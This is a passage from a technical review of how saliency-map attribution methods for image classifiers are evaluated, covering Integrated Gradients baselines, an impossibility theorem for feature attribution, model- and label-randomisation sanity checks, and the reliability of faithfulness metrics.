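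*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the comparison of IG baselines is unfair because the black baseline shifts with the images while the zero baseline stays fixed. An all-zero image is black in the original encoding but white after a shift of −1, so IG with the zero baseline then compares the input with a white image instead of a black one.

The formula for IG supports this objection. If F₂(z) = F₁(z − m) and both the image and the baseline are shifted by m, the difference between them stays the same, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. F₂ also has the same slopes at each blend on the new line as F₁ has at the corresponding blend on the old one. The two maps are therefore identical for any m, including the checkerboard and the cat. The lowest-value baseline failed on the checkerboard because Kindermans and colleagues used a uniform image, whereas a black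 image shifted by the checkerboard is itself a checkerboard.

Input invariance is thus mainly a test of whether the baseline still represents the same image when the encoding changes. Affine scale invariance, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to characterise IG, already covers shifts if the baseline is shifted too. The warning still holds for methods with an implicit baseline of zero, such as gradient times input, whose users may not realise they have chosen a baseline. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing maps, which would undo a constant shift, but they note that it would not protect against every transformation.

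### Credit for pixels that carry no evidence by themselves

The axioms concern the network's function, so treating a map as a description of the data can mislead readers. Suppose x₁ measures an object's brightness plus the lighting, and x₂ measures only the lighting. A network that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the object's brightness. If the object contributes 2 and the lighting 3, the input is (5, 3) and the output is 2. With a baseline of zeros, IG attributes 5 to x₁ and −3 to x₂.

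If the lighting is unrelated to the class, x₂ has no statistical association with the label. Such a feature is called a suppressor because the network uses it to cancel a disturbance in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* considers it a fault for a method to assign importance to suppressors, and lists IG, LRP, LIME, Shapley values, the gradient and pixel flipping among the methods that do so.

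Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is for. The network uses x₂, and changing x₂ alone changes the output, so sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero attribution when x₂ is the only difference from the baseline. An engineer debugging the network needs to know that it uses x₂, but a doctor who reads the map as showing where a disease is visible would be misled. The same conflict arose with ROAR's artificial data.

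### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a user who infers a model's behaviour from the attributions of a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing. Their examples are IG and SHAP. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, usually by averaging over several baselines.

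The theorem treats the use of a map as a test with two possible answers. A user wants to know, say, whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the class score. The user answers yes or no from the attributions, without running the network again. If the map is useful, the user should be more likely to answer "yes" when the true answer is yes than when it is no. The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, and that the set of possible models is rich enough. Piecewise-linear functions with enough pieces qualify, and ReLU networks can represent these.

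Two functions of one feature show how the argument works:

G(x) = ReLU(x)

H(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

G and H both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. G rises steadily, while H rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both, but increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises G to 1.1 and lowers H to 0.9.

A user who sees only the attribution of 1 cannot tell the two functions apart, however they interpret it. If they answer "the score would rise" with probability p, they will be right with probability p for G and wrong with probability p for H.

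The problem remains when the model has other features. Suppose G is one term of a large network's output, and we replace it with H. The difference H − G depends on only one feature and is zero at both the baseline and the input, so IG's attributions for it are all zero. By linearity, the old and new networks have identical maps. The same argument works for SHAP with a single baseline. With several baselines, the bump in H must also cancel out on average.

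Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three tasks. The first is describing how a model behaves near an input, as in the example. The second is detecting spurious features, such as the snow behind the wolves. The third is algorithmic recourse, which means finding what a person could change to get a different decision, such as a loan approval.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might rarely resemble H. The experiments therefore measured how well attributions answer such questions on trained networks. They used ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct "yes" answers against the rate of false ones as the user changes the threshold for saying yes. The curves for IG and SHAP were often close to the diagonal that random guessing would produce.

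Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can outperform more complex attribution methods. For G and H, a single run at x = 1.1 is enough. For a photograph, the number of runs grows with the number of pixels or regions in question. Large changes to the image also bring back the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, which small changes largely avoid.

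### Replies to the theorem

A defender of IG can answer that completeness was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. Ancona and colleagues had already separated the two purposes with an investment example. Suppose the capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The first contributes $105,000 to the result and the second $10,000, and attributions relative to a baseline measure these contributions. Slopes measure the return on the next dollar, which would be far higher in the second investment.

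In this linear case, dividing each contribution by the amount invested recovers the slope, so the attributions contain both answers. The theorem depends on models with enough bends that this division no longer recovers the slope. It also doesn't cover the gradient, which is not complete. The gradient is 1 for G and −1 for H, so it correctly gives the effect of small changes, but it would be useless to a user who wants to know the total contribution of a saturated feature.

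*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) makes a similar distinction for recourse. SHAP divides the output among the features, while a counterfactual explanation shows which features to modify to get another prediction. The paper proves the two equivalent only after altering both. Someone who reads an ordinary SHAP or IG map as advice on what to change is therefore using it for a different task. This distinction defends the methods against the charge of being wrong, but the theorem still matters in practice because people do read maps that way.

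*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) accepts that individual attributions are too limited and proposes scoring groups of features instead. It proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that failure on simple functions is more surprising than failure on functions with many pieces. It also proves a positive result for grouped attributions, which fits the evidence that sums over regions are more reliable than single pixels. But grouping alone does not solve the problem shown by G and H. If the whole image is one group, its attribution is still 1 for both functions, so a user cannot tell whether the score would rise. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but overlooks their recommendation to run the model again.

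IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that this does not make its attributions informative about how the network behaves near the image. Sarpong and Commey describe a different result when they summarise the theorem as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

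## Randomising the model or the labels

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when we erase the learning. Adebayo and colleagues built two sanity checks on this idea. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on randomised labels.

### The two tests

The model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) has these steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
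2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure how similar it is to the original map.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no learned weights remain.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

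For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network on them until it was more than 95% accurate on the training set. The network could only do this by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the saliency maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

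If a map hardly changes in the MPRT, most of what it shows comes from the image and the network's architecture, so an engineer can't use it to find a fault in the weights. This holds only if the correct maps for the trained and random networks would differ, and some critics dispute that they would. A pass shows at most that the map depends on the weights, since a program that drew new random dots each time would also pass. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

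Implementation invariance doesn't conflict with the MPRT, because it only concerns networks with identical outputs.

### Networks and similarity measures

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, for their experiments on ordinary photographs. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 93.9% of test photographs. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages. They also trained two small network designs, one convolutional and one fully connected, separately on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. On MNIST, the networks were 99.2% and 98.7% accurate respectively. The random weights came from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. The label test used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

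They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- **Signed rank correlation** compares the order of the pixels from most negative to most positive.
- **Absolute rank correlation** ignores the signs and compares the order of the pixels by the size of their attributions.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity index) compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches at the same position in both maps.
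- **HOG** (histogram of oriented gradients) records the directions of the edges in each part of a map. The measure is the correlation between the two records.

To calibrate these measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.005 of zero, so a value well above zero indicates real similarity. The calibration doesn't establish how similar the correct maps for a trained and a random network should be, so it gives no threshold for passing the test.

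### Which methods passed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, even with all the weights randomised. Guided backpropagation also produced practically identical maps of a hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate a child's age from bones and for an untrained copy of it.

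Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure used. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

The result for IG and gradient times input depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. In the maps of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the signs depended on the learned weights even though much of the visible shape did not.

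The label test gave similar results. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. Many signs changed in the IG and gradient times input maps, but the digit remained recognisable. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a valid explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

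### Why saliency maps can resemble edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using only the image, so it would fail both tests. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the saliency maps that most resembled the edge detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything except the edges in a photograph and recomputed the maps. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave similar maps for the full photograph and for the edges alone.

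Edges often outline the object that the classifier names, so a viewer who expects the map to highlight a bird, for example, will find the bird in a map that shows only edges. Image networks do use edges, so a map's resemblance to an edge image doesn't prove that the method ignores the network. Testing this requires changing the network.

Two simple models show how an untrained network can produce a convincing picture. The first is a linear model, f(x) = w · x. Its gradient is the list of weights w, which becomes pure noise when the weights are random. IG gives each pixel the attribution

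IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

With a black baseline x′, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, whatever the weights are. The saliency map for a white digit on a black background therefore looks like a speckled picture of the digit even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The shape of the input dominated the result, especially for mostly black images.

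The other model slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Here w ∗ x is the filtered image. For a filter of 3 by 3 weights, the slope for a pixel away from the border is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ × wₖₘ

where k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. The slope depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area they share the same state, so every pixel has the same slope. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the slope.

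A single row of pixels can show the effect. Suppose the brightness is 0.2 up to pixel 4 and 0.8 from pixel 5 on. Each unit adds its own pixel to the one on its left, then subtracts the one on its right. Unit 4 computes 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4, so its ReLU is inactive, while all the others are active.

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
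| Slope | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The slope is 1 in both the dark and the bright area and differs from 1 only near the edge, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers. This can't fully explain plain gradient maps, because randomising the weights of a deep network did change those maps.

### Signed and unsigned maps

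An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended IG in a reply, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods ...*, arguing that the similarity came from taking absolute values and from including pixels that IG must score as zero.

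About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, IG gives all of them zero attribution for any network, so two maps automatically agree on most of the image. We can work out how much this inflates the absolute rank correlation. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps, the remaining values are unrelated positive numbers, and tied pixels share their average rank. For a large image, the correlation is then

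ρ = p / (p + (1 − p)²/3)

With p = 0.5, ρ is about 0.86, and with p = 0.8 it is about 0.98. Two maps that share only their black pixels would therefore look almost identical by this measure.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the MPRT on 50 digits and compared only the pixels that weren't black. The absolute rank correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. It didn't reach zero because IG multiplies the average slope by the pixel's brightness, and the brightness is the same for both networks. When they multiplied the same images by two sets of random numbers, the average correlation was 0.424, close to where the curve had levelled off. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

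They also point out that displaying a map hides its scale. As the weights became random, the score for the original class collapsed and, by completeness, the sum of the IG attributions approached zero. Software usually stretches each map to the full range of brightness, so a map with almost no total attribution can look as strong as the original. Adebayo and colleagues scale their maps this way and argue that losing the total doesn't affect how people perceive the map.

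The two groups largely agree on the numbers, since the later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports that the signed correlation falls to zero. They disagree about whether the signed or the absolute values matter. For a program that uses signed attributions, the fall in correlation is evidence that IG depends on the weights, but a person looking at absolute values may see the same digit whether or not the network is trained. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualisation needs more work, and they don't claim to have shown that IG is trustworthy. Their experiments cover only IG on handwritten digits.

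Kapishnikov and colleagues report that IG passes a visual check when it uses both a black and a white baseline. In their example, a properly trained network gives high attributions to the digit, while the attributions for a network trained on random labels look random. They present this as a comparison with a random network, but it is an example of the label test, not the MPRT. The improvement makes sense because black background pixels differ from the white baseline, so they no longer get zero automatically, and the digit no longer appears merely because the background is blank.

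They also argue that XRAI depends on the network if IG does. This is true of the order of its regions, but the regions' outlines would stay the same however the weights changed, so the maps could still score as similar on a measure that is sensitive to shape.

### How the task affects the outcome

If a method produces similar maps for a trained network and a random one, that counts against it only if the correct maps would differ. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the correct maps may be similar on MNIST. The digit is the only object in the image, so a trained network should depend on it, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. They suspect the same problem on ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

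They treat the task as a confounder, meaning something that influences both the trained network and the images used for the test. To account for it, they define the effect of training on the map of an image x as

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. Adebayo and colleagues used only the usual task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which they knew where the evidence was, and compared the gradient with guided backpropagation on them:

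- One network learned to tell whole digits from digits with half of the image deleted. For a whole digit, guided backpropagation gave this network a clearly different map from that of a random network.
- Another experiment added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both saliency methods marked the object that the network had to recognise.
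- A third experiment placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 learned the task with about 77% accuracy. Both methods marked only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random network and for one without training on the pairs.

These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs, where engineers would use it. The revised criterion is also easy to satisfy, because a clear difference on one invented task is usually enough to make the sum non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the criterion may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They suggest using invented tasks to compare methods for a particular purpose instead of ruling a method out altogether.

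### Why noisy maps score well

Many researchers went beyond the original pass or fail and used the MPRT to rank methods, treating lower similarity as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against this practice, partly because the similarity measures reward noise. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

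The means are μ_A and μ_B, the variances are σ_A² and σ_B², and σ_AB is the covariance, which measures whether the two patches rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the covariance can't be negative, SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is zero, and its size is then at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

With variances of 0.04 and C₂ = 0.0009, this bound is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.011, so a method that produced unrelated noise before and after randomisation would get a nearly perfect score. If the covariance were 0.03 and the means were equal, SSIM would be 0.0609/0.0809, or about 0.75.

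Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps. The squared difference is close to 2 for unrelated maps with means near zero, and gradient and IG maps came close to this in their experiments. They link this to earlier evidence that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise.

The same network and image always give the same gradient map, so its speckle isn't literally noise. Smilkov and colleagues noted that the speckle may even describe the function correctly. The proofs show that we can't tell from a low similarity score whether a map changed because it tracks the weights or because it fluctuates a lot anyway.

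### What survives when the upper layers are random

A second objection concerns the network itself. When a tester randomises only the upper layers, the lower layers still extract the same features from the image. Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the intact lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f can't respond to it either, however g changes. A faithful map should then give that pixel almost no attribution both before and after. In their VGG-16 example, they randomised everything above layer 12 and computed LRP maps. The surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, while facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish stayed visible.

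Large signals from the lower layers also tend to remain important. Suppose a unit receives 10 large inputs and 40 small ones, each large input is at least 10 times as big as any small one, and the unit's new weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones make a bigger one is at most

½ − (1/π) × arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of small inputs / number of large inputs)

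The ratio of sizes, K, is 10 here and γ = √4 = 2, so the probability is about 6%. Regions that produced large signals before randomisation will therefore probably still dominate the map afterwards, although their signs may change.

Architectures with skip connections, such as ResNets, preserve even more, because these connections carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. The LRP map hardly changed, because the part of it that came through the skip connection stayed the same. The map should have stayed similar, since the network's output had too.

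The argument is weaker when the final layer is randomised, because this destroys the prediction. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, the level of chance, as soon as they randomised that layer. But the new score for "fish" is still a random mixture of features that respond to the fish and the hat, so a faithful map of that score should mark many of the same places with different signs and strengths. Some similarity is therefore correct, particularly in an unsigned map, though nobody knows exactly how much.

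### The reversed ranking under occlusion

Binder and colleagues compared the MPRT with an occlusion test on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they selected the 30 regions with the highest average attribution and replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy. They rated a map as better if the class probability fell faster.

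Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and IG in the MPRT, but clearly better than all three under occlusion. Several versions of LRP also beat those three methods under occlusion. Some of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the result, though guided backpropagation was not their method. The researchers acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect standard, because it creates unnatural images and its results depend on what replaces the occluded pixels.

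Both results can be right. Occlusion tests whether the marked regions matter to the trained network, while the MPRT tests whether the map depends on that network's weights. A map that finds strong edges could do well under occlusion because most image classifiers rely on edges, even if the map would look the same for another classifier. This would fit the performance information curves for ResNet50, where an edge detector had a larger area under the accuracy curve than the gradient did. Binder and colleagues could have tested this explanation by including an edge detector in their comparison, but they didn't.

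They accept that changing the weights should change the network and therefore the map. They recommend using the MPRT only as a binary test of whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test, first by reversing the order and randomising the lowest layer first, so that no intact features reach the upper layers. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, SSIM then fell faster for all the methods. Guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original order, now changed clearly, so part of their apparent failure came from the order of randomisation. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, which suggests that noise was still affecting the scores.

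Smooth MPRT reduces this noise before comparing the maps:

1. Make 50 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for each copy with the trained network, and average the maps.
3. Do the same with the partly randomised network.
4. Measure the SSIM between the two averages, and repeat as more layers become random, starting from the bottom.

The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation and LRP hardly changed, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the original gap remained, so noise explains only part of it. Smooth MPRT needs 50 times as many maps, and it evaluates an averaged map that differs from the one a user of the plain gradient would see.

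Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures whether the map becomes more complex when the network is random:

1. Compute the map with the trained network and sort its attributions into 100 bins by value.
2. Calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i.
3. Randomise all the weights, compute a new map and calculate its entropy H′.
4. Calculate the score (H′ − H)/H.

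If the entropy rises from 1.6 to 2.0, for example, the score is 0.25. A higher score is better, assuming that a random network's map should be less orderly. Random maps have about the same entropy before and after, so they score close to zero rather than best. The test takes little compute because it needs only two maps per image.

Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten attribution methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original result. Random maps correctly ranked lower than they had in the MPRT, but in some settings LRP with the ε rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins.

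Efficient MPRT can miss changes in a saliency map because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the high attributions from a wolf to the snow without changing their values, the score would be zero even though the map highlighted a different part of the image. The number of bins and the size of the object can also affect the score.

Hedström and colleagues compared the reliability of the three tests by checking whether each gave stable results under slight disturbances to the images or weights, and different results under severe ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribution methods, Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine and Smooth MPRT in the other seven, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 for the original test and from 0.55 to 0.74 for Efficient MPRT,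 so the repairs made the test somewhat more reliable but left it far from perfect. The maps from all ten attribution methods changed to some extent under randomisation, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten, including guided backpropagation, pass the binary test.

### Object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. They used guided backpropagation, IG and a SmoothGrad version of each to explain the labels and the positions of the boxes.

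For the MPRT, they scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random network's map looked like an edge detector's output or contained artefacts. Higher scores meant greater sensitivity to the weights.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | IG, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

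Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and this detector has none, so the two methods are the same there. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even when the pattern shifted across the image.

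They used only 15 images for the MPRT and set no fixed threshold for a pass. As a result, in some places they describe Faster R-CNN as failing, but elsewhere they say that all the methods pass because the maps changed. For the label test, they trained an SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes. With every method, the maps for this detector differed from those for a properly trained one, although for some objects they differed only in texture and intensity.

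### Transformers and the choice of measure

Researchers now routinely run the MPRT on new attribution methods and on transformers, but they measure the change in different ways. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) relies on visual inspection to show that the maps of the transformer DeiT-small break down as random weights replace those in its attention layers. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), an example on VGG-16 shows the shape of a sea lion disappearing before the fine edges do. We would expect this order when the lowest layers are randomised last, so the example supports the objection to randomising from the top as much as it supports the method.

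Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from separate image patches, which directly gives a saliency map. When they randomised the classification layer, the map's rank and ordinary correlations with the original both fell below 0.5, then stayed roughly level as more layers were randomised. Jeanneret and colleagues regard this as a pass, and it is one under the binary test, but the plateau means that some of the map doesn't depend on the learned weights.

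Whether a method passes the test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, a version of LRP, by randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. HOG similarity stayed at about 0.99 and rank correlation at about 1.00, which would be a clear failure, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticisms and reports absolute rank correlation and HOG instead. This doesn't remove the problem, since Binder and colleagues prove that noise also scores well on rank correlation. The paper reports similarity after randomising every layer, which avoids the objection about intact lower layers. It also assigns a similarity of zero to completely uniform maps, which LIME produces on the paper's randomised ResNet-50 because hiding parts of the image no longer changes the output.

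Tests also differ in how much of the model they randomise. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and compares networks of different sizes. Ten layers are a much larger share of a small network than of a large one, so a smaller change in the large network's map doesn't necessarily mean the map is less faithful.

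Cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions, can also be misleading when maps are smooth. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a transformer produces a map as part of its prediction. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, but the rank correlation between patches had become negative, and only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, about as many as expected by chance. Cosine similarity stays high whenever all the values are positive and close together. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) rank their entries in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

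Of the methods tested on this transformer, IG's maps changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. The similarity stayed close to 1 for RISE and a gradient-based version of attention rollout, although their rankings of patches also deteriorated. Both had done well when the researchers removed parts of the image, but *qZACH-ViT* treats those results with caution because of the MPRT.

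## Whether the evaluations agree and measure what they claim

The tests described so far often rank the same attribution methods differently. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient in the MPRT but better under occlusion, and ROAR and ROAD led to opposite conclusions about two versions of IG. The tests may be noisy measurements of one quantity or measurements of different quantities. To investigate this, researchers have checked how consistent the scores are and built networks for which they know part of the right answer.

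### Reliability tests from psychometrics

A metric is valid if it measures what its users intend, and reliable if its results are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that nobody can establish that a faithfulness metric is valid without knowing the correct maps. But a valid metric must be reliable, and researchers can check reliability without those maps. The paper takes its checks from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. In its analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, each image is an examiner who gives all the tests, and the metric's scores are the marks.

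They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy. For all 10,000 test images, they computed maps using the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values. They used an edge detector as a control. They measured AOPC over the first 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, in both removal orders, and a single-pixel score, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' attributions with the resulting drops in class probability. They ran each metric twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset's mean colour and once with random colours.

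To check whether different images rank the methods the same way, they computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and an α of 0 means the rankings are random. With only two methods and many images, if one method ranks higher on a share p of the images, α is about (2p − 1)². A p of 70% gives an α of 0.16, and an α of 0.48 requires a p of about 85%.

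| Metric | Mean colour, all maps | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, all maps | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel score | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an α below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability, and every value here is well below that. A low α doesn't necessarily mean the metric is faulty, since one method may be more faithful on some images and less faithful on others. The average AOPC scores were also very precise, because each is a mean over 10,000 images. In practice, though, a doctor looking at one scan can't infer from a method's good average that its map of that scan is better than another method's.

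Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether images that score well with one attribution method score well with the others. The average rank correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for AOPC in MoRF order, excluding the edge detector, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel score. The higher figures suggest that much of the variation in AOPC comes from the image, because the classifier's score for some images drops quickly whichever map determines the order in which pixels are changed.

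Finally, they correlated the scores that different metrics gave to the same method's maps.

| Metrics compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF with mean and with random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Single-pixel score and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
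| Single-pixel score and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |

Even scores from the same metric agree only moderately when the replacement colour changes. The signs in the rows with LeRF are easy to misread, because a low AOPC is good in that order. If these are correlations of the raw values, the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that the maps that score best in MoRF order tend to score worst in LeRF order.

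The average rankings conflict as well. In MoRF order, gradient times input came first when removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. In LeRF order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. First, painting an edge with the mean colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so maps that mark edges look worse in MoRF order than they should. Second, in LeRF order, gradient times input and DeepSHAP remove the pixels with negative attributions first. Removing this evidence against the class can hardly raise the probability when the network is already confident, and it was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. Both methods did worse than random removal overall but beat it on the 1,600 images with a confidence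 of 80% or less.

Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network on one dataset, and they present the results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend repeating the checks on the network and data at hand.

### Agreement in later benchmarks

Later benchmarks have found that some metrics agree with each other while others agree with none. *DocXEval* (2026) compared faithfulness metrics on document models that take both text and images as input. AOPC correlated strongly with faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed attributions of random sets of features with the drop in output when those features are replaced. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the other metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity, which measures the squared difference between the output change predicted from a map and the actual change, correlated with none of them.

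Infidelity's low correlation with the other metrics is weak evidence that it measures something different, because it couldn't reliably separate the methods in the same benchmark. A metric that ranks methods almost at random will correlate poorly with any other metric. Strong agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are valid either. AOPC and faithfulness correlation both replace features and record the drop in output, so an unnatural replacement can distort both in the same way.

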